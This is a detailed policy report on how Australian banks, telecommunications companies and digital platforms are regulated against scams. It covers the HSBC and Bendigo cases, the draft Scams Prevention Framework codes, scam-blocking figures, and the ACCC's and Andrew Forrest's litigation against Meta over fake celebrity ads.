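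HSBC's handling of victims was worse. Between January 2020 and August 2024, it received 1,022 reports of unauthorised transactions. It missed the 21-day deadline in 73% of cases and the 45-day deadline in 87%, and its investigations took 144 days on average. Until August 2023, none of its investigation reports mentioned the Code's rules on who should bear the loss. The figures given to managers grouped cases by whether they had been open for up to 89 days, 90 to 180 days, or longer, so managers could not have used them to tell whether the bank was meeting either deadline. HSBC also restricted the accounts or online access of 585 customers after they reported a transaction, without an adequate process for telling them how to regain access.

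The legal basis was HSBC's duty as a licence holder to do everything necessary to provide its services "efficiently, honestly and fairly". Bennett drew on earlier cases to explain this duty. ASIC need not prove that a bank intended to do wrong or broke some other law. The bank does not have to prevent every fraud, but it must anticipate problems and change its procedures when experience reveals their flaws. HSBC fell short because it knew about the gap in its controls, had identified technology that would help close it, and left it open.

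Parliament set a much higher maximum penalty for the fraud-control breaches ($782.5 million each) than for the investigation breaches (about $111.5 million each), yet the investigation breaches attracted more than twice the penalty. They lasted almost five years and affected most of the people who asked the bank for help. Treating victims slowly and carelessly may therefore cost other banks as much as weak fraud detection.

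The Federal Court's HSBC judgment applied a licence condition and did not recognise a duty of care that an individual victim could sue on. Consumer Action Law Centre's *Federal Court scathing on HSBC, bringing legal clarity* reads the case more broadly, as establishing that banks must protect their customers from scams, and accuses HSBC of failing in its "duty of care". The case concerned only unauthorised payments, and because HSBC admitted the breaches and agreed to the penalty, the court did not have to resolve a dispute over how much fraud control is enough. The hearing also did not fully establish who was responsible. Neilson (2026), in *Court accepts HSBC's 'sincere' apology for scam failures despite evidence gaps*, reports that the judge noted the lack of direct evidence about how much senior management knew, and for how long.

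Even so, the licence condition applies to all of a bank's financial services. ASIC could use similar reasoning against a bank that knew its customers were sending money to scammers and neglected available controls, although proving that those controls were necessary would be harder.

The penalty goes to the federal government, so victims have to rely on a separate compensation programme. That programme had paid about $21.5 million by the day of the judgment, with more payments to come. HSBC had also recovered $6.5 million and returned it to customers. According to Business News Australia's *ASIC seeks $35m penalty after HSBC admits to systemic scam-protection failures*, the transactions in the case totalled $34.6 million.

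### The Bendigo decision and when a bank must ask questions

AFCA went further in a decision of 24 April 2026, because this time the customers had authorised the payment. Mallesons report that AFCA ordered Bendigo and Adelaide Bank to refund $475,000 to the trustees of a self-managed superannuation fund, a small retirement fund that its members run.

A scammer had emailed the trustees a payment instruction for an investment. It carried one bank's logo, but the account number was for the scammer's account at another bank. The trustees forwarded the document to Bendigo and then went to a branch to make the payment. The discrepancy was not apparent from the instruction itself, but checking the BSB, the six-digit number that identifies an Australian bank and branch, would have revealed it. Bendigo's staff did not notice it. AFCA decided that the discrepancy was nonetheless enough to put the bank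 on inquiry, and that Bendigo should not have made the payment until someone had clarified where the money was meant to go.

The decision is easy to defend on its facts. Bendigo had the document before the customers arrived, the sum was large, and a bank can look up a BSB far more easily than a customer can. It is harder to say how far the decision should extend. Banks ordinarily have to carry out their customers' instructions, and most payers don't send their bank the scammer's paperwork, so the bank has no logo to compare with the account number they type into its app.

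A New Zealand case had the opposite outcome. In the Banking Ombudsman's *Bank acted reasonably when reviewing payment*, a couple lost money on an overseas payment that their bank had reviewed. The ombudsman applied a similar principle, that a bank must make inquiries if it detects, or should have detected, the warning signs of a scam, but found no such signs in a payment to a joint account holder overseas. Banks also did not yet have to match names with account numbers. The outcome of such cases therefore depends heavily on what information reaches the bank.

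Another reason AFCA's next decision is difficult to predict is that it decides what is fair in all the circumstances and, as Wood, Jolley and Varan (2026) point out in *Navigating the Draft SPF Code*, its earlier decisions do not bind it. But a decision binds the bank if the customer accepts it, and the bank has no direct right of appeal. AFCA's current rules allow it to award up to $631,500 for a direct financial loss, which was enough to cover the trustees' refund in full.

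Bendigo's other recent case was instead about weaknesses in authentication, testing and governance. *Bendigo Bank hit with $8m penalty over Alliance Bank cyber breach* (Martin, 2026) reports that the prudential regulator, which oversees the soundness of banks, won an $8 million penalty over these weaknesses in November, after a hacker got into 257 customer accounts.

### Complaints against the receiving bank

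The bank that holds the scammer's account may have had better warning of a scam than the victim's bank, particularly if earlier victims had complained. For years, however, AFCA could consider only the complainant's own bank. CHOICE reported on a family who sent $2.5 million to scammers' accounts at Westpac, ANZ, Commonwealth Bank and Bendigo Bank, none of which would help them. In another case, scammers opened accounts at Great Southern Bank in a woman's name, but the bank could not legally give her information about the accounts because she was not its customer.

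Since 12 March 2026, a scam victim has been able to complain to AFCA about a bank that received the money, and someone whose identity a scammer used can complain about the bank that opened the account. Neither needs to be the bank's customer. HWL Ebsworth's *AFCA's new rules and the Scams Prevention Framework* adds that AFCA can bring several banks into one complaint and divide liability among them in proportion. Victims, who cannot see the banks' records, therefore don't have to work out which bank was at fault.

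The steps a receiving bank must take to avoid liability are less clear. AFCA says it will apply a standard of "good industry practice" and consider whether the bank followed its own policies. Wood and colleagues object that this could encourage banks to keep their policies vague, because vague policies contain fewer commitments to breach. The objection has some force, but vague policies would also be poor evidence of good practice. A more serious problem is that there is not yet a dedicated set of rules for receiving banks, so a bank may learn the standard only when AFCA decides that it has failed to meet it.

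Banks can nevertheless anticipate much of what AFCA will ask. Salimbeni, Shackell and colleagues (2026), in *AFCA expands scam jurisdiction*, expect AFCA to look at how the bank checked the account holder's identity, how quickly it acted once it had reason for suspicion, and how well it shared information with the other banks involved. A bank will need records to answer these questions and a way to handle complaints from people who aren't its customers, since AFCA expects victims to complain to the receiving bank first.

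### Checks before the money leaves

Treasury's draft bank code, published in May 2026, would turn many of these expectations into enforceable duties. Banks already provide some of the controls under the Scam-Safe Accord, the industry's own anti-scam commitments. The Australian Banking Association's *Banks welcome draft scams codes progress* (2025) cites name checks and warnings before risky payments as examples.

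**Name checks.** In its *Annual Review 2021–22*, AFCA called for banks to match account names, years before Australian banks began to introduce Confirmation of Payee. Under the draft code, the check starts when a customer enters payment details. If the customer enters a name, BSB and account number, the bank must let them verify whether the three match. If they pay to a phone number or email address instead, the bank must show the name registered to it. After a mismatch, the bank must warn the customer that the payment may be a scam and offer them the chance to stop. The draft's wording on warnings mentions a mismatch in the BSB and account number but omits the name, presumably by mistake, since the check is meant to catch wrong names.

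The check works best when a scammer claims to be a business that the victim already pays. In a payment redirection scam, for example, a criminal changes the account number on a real invoice, and the name on the receiving account probably won't match the business's. The duty is not limited to online banking, so the check might also have helped the Bendigo trustees in the branch if the name they gave differed from the one on the scammer's account.

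A scammer can defeat the check by giving the victim the mule's real name and explaining, for example, that the account belongs to the fund's custodian. The names then match, and the victim may take this as proof that the investment is real. The explanation is more persuasive when it comes in the cloned voice of a relative or adviser.

**Targeted warnings.** The draft requires banks to identify the kinds of transactions that carry a high risk of being scams. When a customer attempts one, the bank must give a clear, timely warning that is relevant to the particular risk and explains what the customer can do about it. A warning about fake investment funds should therefore appear when someone makes a large first payment to a new investment account, rather than as a general notice on every transfer.

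Scammers can prepare a victim for the bank's warning. If a caller whose voice the victim trusts has already said that the bank will try to interfere, the warning seems to confirm that the caller knows how banks behave.

**Questions, limits and holds.** For the same high-risk transactions, the bank must take proportionate action to find out whether a payment is a scam before it is made, and to limit such transactions. The draft does not fix the amount at which a limit applies or the length of a delay. A bank could ask what the payment is for, hold it overnight, lower the customer's daily limit or refuse to send money to a particular destination.

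A delay gives the bank time to investigate and the customer time to speak to someone other than the scammer. But an investigation often relies on the customer's answers. Banking Ombudsman's *Victim failed to answer scam questionnaire truthfully* (2026) describes a New Zealander, Finn, who lost $65,000 to an online job scam. He paid cryptocurrency merchants and also withdrew cash, which he put into a cryptocurrency ATM. The bank refused to refund the loss in full because he had authorised the payments, but offered him $6,250, plus $3,000 for the time it took to investigate.

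Finn's case shows that a coached customer can give false answers and that a limit on transfers achieves little if the customer can withdraw cash instead. Scammers can also stay below a limit by asking for several smaller payments. If a bank phones to confirm a payment, the real customer may answer and repeat what the scammer has told them to say. If an intruder controls the account and has redirected the customer's phone number, a clone of the customer's voice might deceive bank staff directly.

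Some banks have asked for firmer rules on when they must act, and Wood and colleagues criticise the draft for relying on general terms such as "proportionate action". Fixed thresholds would make it easier for banks to know whether they had complied and for victims to prove a breach. But scammers would also learn the thresholds, and a rule that delayed every large payment would hold up legitimate ones, such as house purchases. A reasonable compromise would be to set fixed minimum controls for a few high-risk situations and leave the rest to banks' discretion.

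**Transaction and account monitoring.** Banks must monitor payments for anything unusual, including departures from the customer's earlier pattern. They must also watch for changes to contact details, passwords and security settings, which may mean someone is taking over the account. When a bank has reasonable grounds to suspect a scam, it must find the related transactions and accounts and contact affected customers to verify their identity and payments. The draft does not specify how the bank should verify them. The method matters more now that convincing voice clones make a familiar voice on the phone poor evidence of identity.

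The technology in the HSBC case is well suited to catching intruders, who use unfamiliar devices and type differently from the customer, but less suited to authorised payment scams, in which the real customer makes the payment from home on their own phone. The bank then has to rely on other signs, such as an unusual amount, a new recipient or a receiving account that appears in earlier reports. If the scammer has the customer start with small payments and increase them gradually, a later large transfer may look less unusual.

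### Opening, finding and freezing mule accounts

The draft code requires a bank to verify the identity of each customer it serves directly, but again does not specify how. Wood and colleagues recommend checking identity documents through the government's Document Verification Service or an equivalent, and looking for suspicious patterns across applications, such as several applicants giving the same address or presenting passports with consecutive serial numbers. These checks should catch many accounts opened with stolen identities. Looking for patterns could also expose applicants who use an AI-generated face to get past a weak selfie check.

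Identity checks do much less against a mule who opens an account honestly and later sells or lends it, because the person's documents and face are real. The bank can detect the mule only from later activity in the account, such as a student's account that suddenly receives large sums from strangers and sends them on within minutes. Salimbeni and colleagues argue that banks should search their existing accounts for such patterns instead of waiting for another bank to report one.

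The draft requires a victim's bank to ask for the money back as soon as practicable once it reasonably believes that a payment was part of a scam. The receiving bank must then take reasonable steps to help. A customer who notices the fraud the same afternoon may get something back, but an investor who trusts a fake trading website for two months will almost certainly be too late. Scammers therefore have good reason to keep reassuring a victim after the payment, and AI makes this cheaper to do.

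If a bank reasonably believes that one of its accounts is being used in a scam, it must close, freeze or restrict the account in proportion to the risk. If the account belongs to an innocent customer who has lost control of it, the bank must restore their access as soon as possible. This requirement would address one of HSBC's failures. The duty to block accounts begins at the point where the Act's 28-day protection from lawsuits ends, and the final code could address this mismatch.

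### What banks' own figures can show

Evidence on how well these controls work is limited. Times News Group's *Bendigo Bank ups the ante in fraud, scam prevention* (2025) reports that Bendigo stopped $47 million in potential fraud and scam payments in the year to June 2025. The article describes this as both a 36% improvement on the previous year and a 36% reduction. A change in either direction would be hard to interpret. The amount stopped could rise because controls improved, scammers attacked more often or the bank blocked more honest payments, and it could fall because detection worsened or scammers made fewer attempts.

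Bendigo's total also combines fraud with scams and does not separate the effects of name checks, holds and monitoring, so it cannot show how much Confirmation of Payee contributed. Individual cases are somewhat better evidence that intervention can work. Bendigo Bank's *FY25 millions of dollars of potential fraud and scam payments stopped* describes a 75-year-old Queensland woman who rang a fraudulent number after a fake pop-up appeared on her computer. The bank interrupted the scam and says it prevented a potential $40,000 loss.

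A more useful measure would follow customers after a warning or hold, and count a loss as prevented only if they don't make the payment later through another bank. Banks would also need to publish how many legitimate payments they delayed, since a bank could stop almost every scam by stopping almost every unusual payment.

### The banks' case for sharing liability

Banks argue that even good payment controls come too late, because a scammer may already have spent weeks winning the customer's trust on services that the bank cannot see. The ABA therefore considers the inclusion of digital platforms the SPF's most important feature. Its chief executive, Simon Birmingham, said that platforms "can play the greatest role in stopping scams at the source" and called for them to verify advertisers and block scammers. He also cited documents obtained by Reuters that, according to the ABA, show Meta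 earned about 10% of its annual revenue from scam advertisements.

The argument for making platforms liable as well as banks is strong for investment scams that begin with an advertisement, because removing one ad can protect thousands of people, whereas a bank has to persuade each victim separately not to pay. If only banks were liable, a platform would have little financial reason to turn away a profitable advertiser.

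The argument is weaker when banks use it to seek a smaller share for themselves. The ABA represents the businesses that would otherwise pay most of the compensation, and many scams begin with a call or text and involve no advertisement. However a scam begins, scammers who want a bank transfer need an account to receive it. The bank that opened that account can see the money passing through it, so a platform's failure to remove an advertisement does not excuse the bank's failure to act on repeated reports about the account.

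## Telecommunications companies: scam calls and text messages

Telecommunications companies had binding duties on scams years before Parliament created the SPF. An industry code registered by ACMA has covered scam calls since December 2020 and scam texts since July 2022.

### The code on scam calls and texts

A scam call can cross several companies' networks before the victim's phone rings, so the victim's own phone company may know nothing about the caller. Carriers own the network equipment. They also run the international gateways through which overseas calls enter Australia (ACMA 2022). Carriage service providers sell phone services, often over a carrier's network.

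For this reason, the code requires companies to trace scam calls as well as block them. To trace a call, each company asks the one that passed it on where it came from, until they find the company that first let it in. According to *Crackdown sees more than half a billion scam calls blocked* (Bragg, 2022), companies must also share information with one another and report scam calls to the authorities. They have similar duties for texts, and every quarter they tell ACMA how much they have blocked.

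| Quarter | Scam calls blocked | Scam texts blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July to September 2022 | 143.7 million | 47.8 million |
| April to June 2023 | 256 million | 85 million |
| October to December 2025 | 109.9 million | 41.1 million |
| January to March 2026 | 109.3 million | 45.2 million |

The figures for the two earlier quarters come from ChannelNews' *Telcos Block One Billion Scam Texts/Calls In Last Financial Year*, and the later ones come from ACMA's *Action on scams, spam and telemarketing* (2026) and its successor, ACMA (2026). The running total passed four billion in early 2026.

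These figures are poor evidence of how well the code works, because they leave out the calls and texts that got through. In 2023, the communications minister called the record quarter proof that the code was working. Companies now block less than half as many calls, which by the same reasoning would mean the code has become much less effective. More likely, scammers are making fewer mass attempts, though they may also have become better at avoiding the filters.

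### Faked numbers and the SMS Sender ID Register

The number shown on a phone's screen is sent with the call as calling line identification. The caller's equipment can supply it, so a scammer abroad can enter an Australian bank's number. The victim sees that number unless a company carrying the call checks it.

Texts have a similar weakness. A business can send them under a name, such as "AusPost" or "myGov", instead of a number. Phones group messages by that name, so a scam text can appear in the same thread as real ones, as iiNet's *Text messages* warns customers. Someone who scrolls up to check a scam text sent under their bank's name may find years of real messages from the bank.

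The SMS Sender ID Register, which went live on 1 July 2026, is meant to stop scammers from sending texts under a business's name. A business registers its name through a telecommunications company, which must verify that the business has a clear and legitimate reason to use it, such as a matching trademark (ACMA, 2025). If a text arrives under an unregistered name, the telecommunications company must replace the name with "Unverified", and the phone groups all such messages in one thread. Keeping impostors out of a bank's thread may help more than the label, because it works even for people who have never heard of the register.

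Most names were registered after March. At the end of that month, 2,761 organisations had registered 3,648 names. ACMA's *Some text messages to look different from 1 July* (2026) put the number of names at more than 17,000 shortly before the launch. ACMA's *SMS Sender ID Register goes live to help protect Australians from scams* (2026) explains that companies label unregistered messages instead of blocking them to give legitimate businesses time to register. But people who see "Unverified" above a genuine reminder from their dentist may learn to ignore the label. The industry expects to block unregistered names eventually, which would solve that problem.

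It is too early to say whether the register has reduced impersonation. The latest blocking figures end three months before the register began, and there are no published results from its first months.

The register also depends on how carefully telecommunications companies check their customers. The older code already required them to obtain evidence that a customer had a legitimate reason for using a name, and Business News Australia's *ACMA cracks down on three telcos for allowing SMS scams* describes action against three companies in 2023. The register protects only names, so a scammer can still text from an ordinary mobile number and claim to be the bank in the message.

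### What the SPF code would add

The Minister for Communications will make the SPF code for telecommunications, and the Assistant Treasurer will make the others. The draft telecommunications code published in May 2026, which Gilbert + Tobin summarise clause by clause, puts more emphasis on stopping scammers from getting a phone service.

Under the draft code, a company would have to verify each customer's identity before supplying a service. For high-risk services, such as bulk texting or the use of Australian numbers from overseas, it would also have to check that the customer has the right to use the number and a legitimate purpose. The draft does not specify how to verify identity. In a joint submission published by Consumer Action (2026), consumer groups object that this leaves no detailed rules for verifying new customers on postpaid plans, because the existing rules do not cover them.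 They want the code to require several independent identity documents. They also want alternatives for people who lack these documents, because identity checks have already prevented some First Nations customers from activating prepaid phones.

The groups also want a limit on how many prepaid SIM cards one person can register. Australia has no legal limit, and Telstra allows 35 prepaid services per customer. Singapore allows three prepaid and ten postpaid SIMs per person. A limit well below 35 would inconvenience few households, but scammers could get around it by paying other people to register SIMs, as they pay people to open mule accounts.

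The draft is stricter about faked numbers. Companies could not carry an overseas call that displays an Australian number unless they had verified that it was legitimate. If the call displays a mobile number, for example, they could check whether that phone is roaming abroad. They would also have to block calls that display a number on a "Do Not Originate" list, which contains numbers never used for outgoing calls. A bank could list its fraud hotline to stop scammers from appearing to call from it.

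Other duties concern scams already under way. Companies would have to monitor their networks in real time and use automated filters to look for scam phone numbers, email addresses and links in texts. If the company that delivers a call or text has grounds to suspect a scam, it would have five business days to notify the company where the traffic originated or entered the network. That is a long time when a scammer can change numbers in minutes, but the delivering company would have to block the number or attach a warning while it investigates.

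Once a company confirms a scam, it must also warn people who try to ring the scammer's number. A warning could have helped Mr T, the HSBC customer who rang the number in a fake text. Companies already do some of this voluntarily. In 2025 the National Anti-Scam Centre gave Optus hundreds of numbers that scammers had put in fake invoices, emails and pop-up warnings, so that Optus could block calls to them.

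The consumer groups argue that the draft ties companies' duties to act on intelligence too closely to phone numbers. A scammer who sends the same fraudulent link from a hundred numbers is running one scam, and a company that investigates each number separately cannot keep up. The filtering duty partly addresses this criticism because it covers links.

The industry wants duties to fit each company's role. Communications Alliance (2024), which represented the industry, pointed out that an internet provider that only supplies access has a different role from a carrier. Treasury took up the point, asking in its consultation whether the draft had matched duties to roles correctly.

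### ACMA's penalties and the SpinTel case

ACMA's largest recent scam penalties have been for failing to protect customers' phone numbers and accounts, rather than for failing to block calls. Scammers exploit these failures by getting a phone company to move a victim's number to a SIM card they control, sometimes by transferring it to another company. They then receive the one-time codes that the victim's bank sends by text. A 2020 standard requires extra identity checks before a transfer, and a 2022 determination (Federal Register of Legislation, 2022) requires multi-factor authentication for other high-risk requests.

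| Company | Announced | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circles.Life | May 2025 | $413,000 |
| Exetel | August 2025 | $694,860 |
| Optus | November 2025 | $826,000 |
| Southern Phone | December 2025 | $2.5 million |
| Lycamobile | February 2026 | $376,200 |
| SpinTel | May 2026 | $59,400 |

Lycamobile failed to carry out the required checks on 131 number transfers, and customers reported losses of at least $175,000. Mallesons report that scammers used a weakness in SpinTel's systems to get one-time verification codes. SpinTel paid the penalty and gave ACMA an 18-month enforceable undertaking to review and improve its security.

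Breaches of the scam calls and texts code itself had milder consequences. ACMA finished three investigations under that code in 2025 and directed VoiceHub, TeleSign and Buroserv to comply.

A company that breaks the Sender ID Register's rules faces a penalty of up to $250,000 per contravention. The maximum for breaching an SPF code starts at around $10 million, or 40 times as much, and even a small fraction of that would be a serious cost for a company of SpinTel's size. The highest SPF maximum, around $50 million, is about 840 times what SpinTel paid, but comparing a maximum with an actual payment exaggerates the change, because courts can set penalties far below the maximum, as in the HSBC case.

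The SPF might not cover a case like SpinTel's, because an intruder who takes codes directly from a company's systems may never deceive the customer. ACMA will therefore still need its older rules after March 2027.

### Fewer scam texts reported, but larger losses

Scamwatch received 77,365 reports of scam texts in 2024 and 29,058 in 2025, a fall of 62%. Over the same period, reported losses from scams that began with a text rose from $14.0 million to $17.9 million.

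The most likely explanation is that the mix of scams changed. A fake toll notice sent to a million phones produces many reports and few losses, and it is also the easiest kind of text to block, because filters can recognise thousands of nearly identical messages. A friendly greeting with no link is harder to detect. In ICPA's *New Cyber Scam Trends & Telstra’s Latest Security Initiatives*, Telstra describes a move from mass texts to a "low and slow" approach, in which scammers use AI to write personal messages and build trust over time. Telstra sells scam protection and has an interest in saying that its filters forced the change, but Scamwatch data partly supports its account. Text-message contact contributed to a doubling of job scam reports in 2025, and these scams often involve long conversations.

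A few victims can also change the total considerably. Only 1,603 of the 2025 text reports involved a loss, and the National Anti-Scam Centre attributes the increase partly to several large losses from job scams, investment scams and phishing. Twenty losses of $200,000 each would be enough to account for the whole rise.

The Centre suggests that reports may have fallen partly because people are tired of reporting, report elsewhere or fail to recognise more sophisticated scams, including those that use AI. But reports of all scams to Scamwatch fell by only 20%, and reports of phone scams by 9%, so a general decline in reporting cannot explain most of the drop in reports of scam texts.

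Complaints to ACMA about scam texts also fell, from 334 in 2023–24 to 87 in 2024–25. The improvement may have stalled, since ACMA received 64 in the first nine months of 2025–26, almost the same monthly rate as the year before.

Reported losses from scam calls fell by about a third in 2025, to $72.5 million, but were still four times the losses from scam texts. The number of people who reported losing money after a call fell by only 8%, so most of the drop in losses came from smaller losses per victim. Meanwhile, losses from scams that began online rose to $158.5 million, which may mean that some scammers have moved online from the phone network.

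### Messaging apps, overseas numbers and cloned voices

When a conversation moves to an encrypted messaging app, the phone company carries only encrypted data and cannot filter the messages. It can therefore stop a romance or job scam only at the beginning, often with just one harmless-looking text to judge by. The SPF treats these apps as digital platforms.

The rules on faked numbers do not stop overseas callers who display their real numbers. Under the draft code, customers could ask their phone company to block all calls and texts from non-Australian numbers, and the company would have five business days to do it. This might suit a retiree who knows nobody abroad, but it would be little use to an international student whose family lives overseas. Students are among the main targets of scammers who impersonate Chinese officials. People from culturally and linguistically diverse communities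 made 7% of the 2025 reports about scams that rely on threats but suffered 53% of the losses, mostly because of these impersonations.

TPG Telecom is trying to waste scammers' time instead. In a trial with the company Apate.AI, chatbots pose as victims to keep scammers talking and extract information from them. The bots had occupied scammers for a combined seven months by the time of the National Anti-Scam Centre's report. That is less than a year of one person's work, while the Myanmar operation that Gressel and colleagues described employed about 300 people. The information the bots collect may be more useful than the delay.

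A cloned voice on an ordinary call is the hardest case for a phone company. Its systems check the number, route and volume of calls. If a scammer uses a properly registered Australian SIM to ring one parent in a daughter's voice, all three look normal. Detecting the clone would mean analysing the audio of private conversations, which the draft code does not require. The draft would let companies attach a trust marking to calls after verifying the customer's identity, right to use the number and purpose. But the marking would apply only to the number, and a parent who saw it might be more inclined to believe the voice.

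## Digital platforms: scam advertising and false celebrity endorsements

A platform that sells a scammer an advertisement holds the picture, text, link and advertiser's account details before any victim sees the ad, whereas a phone company knows almost nothing about what a scammer says on a call. Australian law has so far made little use of platforms' access to this information. The SPF code for platforms is still a draft, and two court cases over fake celebrity endorsements, one in Australia and one in the United States, have run for years without a ruling on whether Meta is liable.

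### How the advertisement reaches an investor

A scammer opens an advertiser account or takes over one belonging to a real business, then uploads a deepfake of a celebrity with text and a link. The platform reviews the ad, mostly with automated systems, and its algorithms help decide who sees it. According to the ACCC, as quoted in the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Meta publishes billions of different ads every day and shows each Facebook user a different selection. The celebrity may therefore never see the ad, and an investigator looking for it may not find it.

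The ad's link leads to a landing page, where the same celebrity appears to use and recommend a cryptocurrency trading product. The page invites visitors to sign up, which gives the scammers contact details for people who are already partly convinced. Some ads carry a cloaked link, which hides its real destination by redirecting visitors to another page. A platform that checks the link only once may approve a different page from the one the victim later sees.

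The platform charges for showing the ad or for each click, so it earns money whether or not the investment exists. The ABA's claim that scam ads bring in about 10% of Meta's revenue comes from internal documents that Reuters reported on in November 2025. The figure, a projection for 2024 equal to about US$16 billion, also covered ads for banned goods. Reuters also reported that Meta banned advertisers only when its systems rated fraud at least 95% certain, and charged higher prices to those it merely suspected. Meta replied that the documents gave a selective picture, that the estimate was rough and included many legitimate ads, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months.

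Even if the true share is much lower than 10%, the pricing policy shows Meta's conflict of interest. A higher price may drive some scammers away, but Meta earns more from each one who stays. *Rhode Island sues Meta, alleging it profits from scam ads* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US state accuses Meta of helping to create the ads as well as profiting from them.

### Referrals and voluntary checks in Australia

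Until the SPF duties start, Australian authorities mostly depend on platforms' cooperation. In 2025, the National Anti-Scam Centre referred more than 9,000 ads and links to Google and Meta, a tiny number compared with the billions of ads Meta publishes every day. The Centre can refer only what somebody has noticed. The number of referrals does not measure how quickly the platforms acted or how many people clicked first, which would better indicate whether the referrals protected anyone.

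Platforms can also check advertisers before their ads run. Since August 2022, Google has required financial advertisers in Australia to show that they are authorised by ASIC, and Meta introduced a similar check in February 2025. Reported losses from scams that began online still rose in 2025. This suggests that checking only advertisers who say they sell financial products is not enough, since a scammer can describe the ad as something else. It does not prove that the checks failed, because the figure also includes scams that did not involve paid ads, and losses might have risen further without the checks.

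### The ACCC's case against Meta

Before the SPF, the ACCC had to rely on general laws against misleading conduct. In 2022 it sued Meta over ads in which well-known Australians seemed to endorse cryptocurrency and other money-making schemes. The ACCC alleged that Meta left such ads running even after celebrities complained about similar ones. Meta said it would defend the case, according to ARY News' *Australia sues Facebook owner Meta over scam ads*.

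The ACCC's case against Meta is legally difficult because advertisers wrote the false claims. In 2013 the High Court held that Google had not itself made the misleading statements in ads it displayed beside search results. The ACCC therefore focuses on Meta's own conduct. It argues that Meta targeted the ads at users, gave those users assurances, and failed to adopt reasonable safeguards or add warnings even though it knew about the problem. It says this conduct led people to believe that the celebrities in the ads supported the schemes or that the schemes were genuine. The ACCC also argues that Meta made misleading representations of its own and was an accessory to the scammers' conduct.

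Meta has twice asked the court to strike out the claim before trial. It succeeded in August 2024, but the court let the ACCC file a new version, which limited the alleged breaches to 245 identified ads. Meta objected that this version still did not connect each proposed safeguard to each ad, and that the meanings of "reasonable" safeguards and "Celeb-Bait" ads were unclear.

On 5 September 2025, Justice Abraham rejected these objections. The ACCC says that any one of its safeguards would have reduced the number of ads with certain features, and so would have made the 245 ads, which all have those features, less likely to be published. The judge found this reasoning clear enough to go to trial and did not accept that Meta misunderstood the case. Meta had not complained about the word "reasonable" in its first application, and it explained that this was because the earlier claim had "so many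 problems".

The ruling settled only that the ACCC's case has some chance of success. There was no sign of a trial judgment by early December 2026, more than four years after the ACCC sued. Under the SPF, the ACCC would have to prove only that Meta failed to take reasonable steps against scams, not that Meta's own conduct misled anyone. That removes the hardest legal question, but the parties would probably still argue about which safeguards were reasonable and how many ads those safeguards would have stopped.

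### Andrew Forrest's case in the United States

Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, is suing Meta in a federal court in California over Facebook ads that used his likeness to promote fake investments. He says thousands of these ads have appeared since 2019. In June 2024, Judge Casey Pitts allowed two of his arguments to proceed (Claims Journal, 2024). The first is that Meta was negligent because it failed to run its advertising business in a commercially reasonable way. The second is that Meta itself misused his name and likeness, because it allegedly earned more from ads that showed him.

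Meta relies on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an American law that generally protects internet companies from liability for what their users post. Forrest's lawyers reply that Meta did more than host the scam ads, because its AI tools optimised and personalised them, so Meta helped to create the version each victim saw. The best evidence would be Meta's records of the finished ads.

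On 10 August 2026, Judge Pitts found that Meta had destroyed many of those records or allowed their deletion, despite a duty to preserve evidence that began in 2019. Meta said it had needed two years to discover that the data existed in its own systems, which the judge called "simply not credible". B360's *US judge rules Meta hid evidence in Australian tycoon fake ad case* (2026) reports that he found gross negligence but no intent to cause harm.

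The sanctions help Forrest. According to Cyber Daily's *Get Zucked! Meta sanctioned over ‘gross negligence’ in Andrew Forrest scam case* (2026), the judge will tell the jury to treat each missing record as an instance in which Meta's tools helped create a scam ad. Meta also cannot argue that Forrest needed the lost data to prove his case, and it must pay his costs. The case could still end before it reaches a jury if the court rules that Section 230 gives Meta immunity. As of August, the court was expected to hear that argument by the end of 2026.

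Another case in the same court gives his argument some support. In March 2026 a judge refused to dismiss a claim against Meta by investors who had clicked on ads with fake endorsements from business personalities and then lost money in a pump-and-dump scheme. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Set to Face Fraudulent Pennystock Scam Advertisement Claims* (2026) reports that Section 230 did not protect Meta at that stage because the investors alleged that the scammers had used Meta's generative AI tools. Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) reports that the same judge dismissed a companion case about a similar scheme that day.

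Law360's *Meta Beats Investors' Suit Over AI-Powered Facebook Scams* reports that the investors eventually lost on a different ground, because federal securities law barred their state-law claims. This should be less of an obstacle for Forrest, who is suing over his own likeness and not over a loss on shares. But because his claim is about his own likeness, a victory would not compensate the Australians who believed the ads.

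### What the draft platform code would require

Treasury's May 2026 draft applies to large social media, messaging and search services. For search engines, it covers only advertising, so the code does not cover a fake trading site that appears in the ordinary results. The table shows what the draft decides and what it leaves to each platform.

| Duty | What the draft settles | What it leaves open |
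| --- | --- | --- |
| Verify advertisers | Checks on past bans, authority to act for the business, licences and charity registration, all before the ad appears | Much of the method |
| Review ads | A review before publication, including the advertiser's other ads | Which signs of a scam to look for |
| Suspend suspected ads | No display in Australia until the investigation ends | How soon after the suspicion arises |
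| Remove confirmed scams | Removal, blocks on similar material and bans for those responsible | A deadline in hours or days |
| Handle user reports | Reports accepted at any time and acknowledged within 24 hours | What counts as timely help |
| Warn users at high risk | A clear warning within the service, with advice on reporting | Who is at high risk |

The licence check could be the most effective measure against fake investments. If an ad promotes something that requires an Australian licence, the platform must confirm that the advertiser holds one, even if the product does not exist. According to Australian Treasury's *Explanatory Statement* (2026), platforms need not check whether the advertiser obeys its licence conditions. They may look for obvious mismatches, such as an ad aimed at the general public from a business licensed to deal only with wholesale clients.

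Licence numbers are public, so a scammer can copy one. The check therefore depends on another requirement, that the platform confirm the person placing the ad represents the business. The draft proposes comparing the person's details with company and business registers and registered trademarks. This should expose a crude impostor, but it may not catch someone who has taken over a real company's advertiser account. Platforms must verify an advertiser again if they learn that its information may be wrong, but this helps only if they notice the takeover.

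Some scam ads may avoid the licence check because they don't mention a product. For example, an ad can show a fake news story about a celebrity's sudden wealth, with the sales pitch appearing only on the landing page. The platform would have to recognise the scam from the ad's images, wording or link destination. The explanatory statement suggests that platforms should keep checking where links lead after an ad has appeared, if this is technically feasible.

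The code would also require platforms to act with less certainty. The 95% threshold that Reuters reported was for banning an advertiser. Under the draft, a platform must suspend an ad when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a scam, and must ban the people responsible when it has reasonable grounds to believe the ad is one. Both standards require far less than 95% certainty. If Meta still uses that threshold in March 2027, it will probably have to change it for Australian ads.

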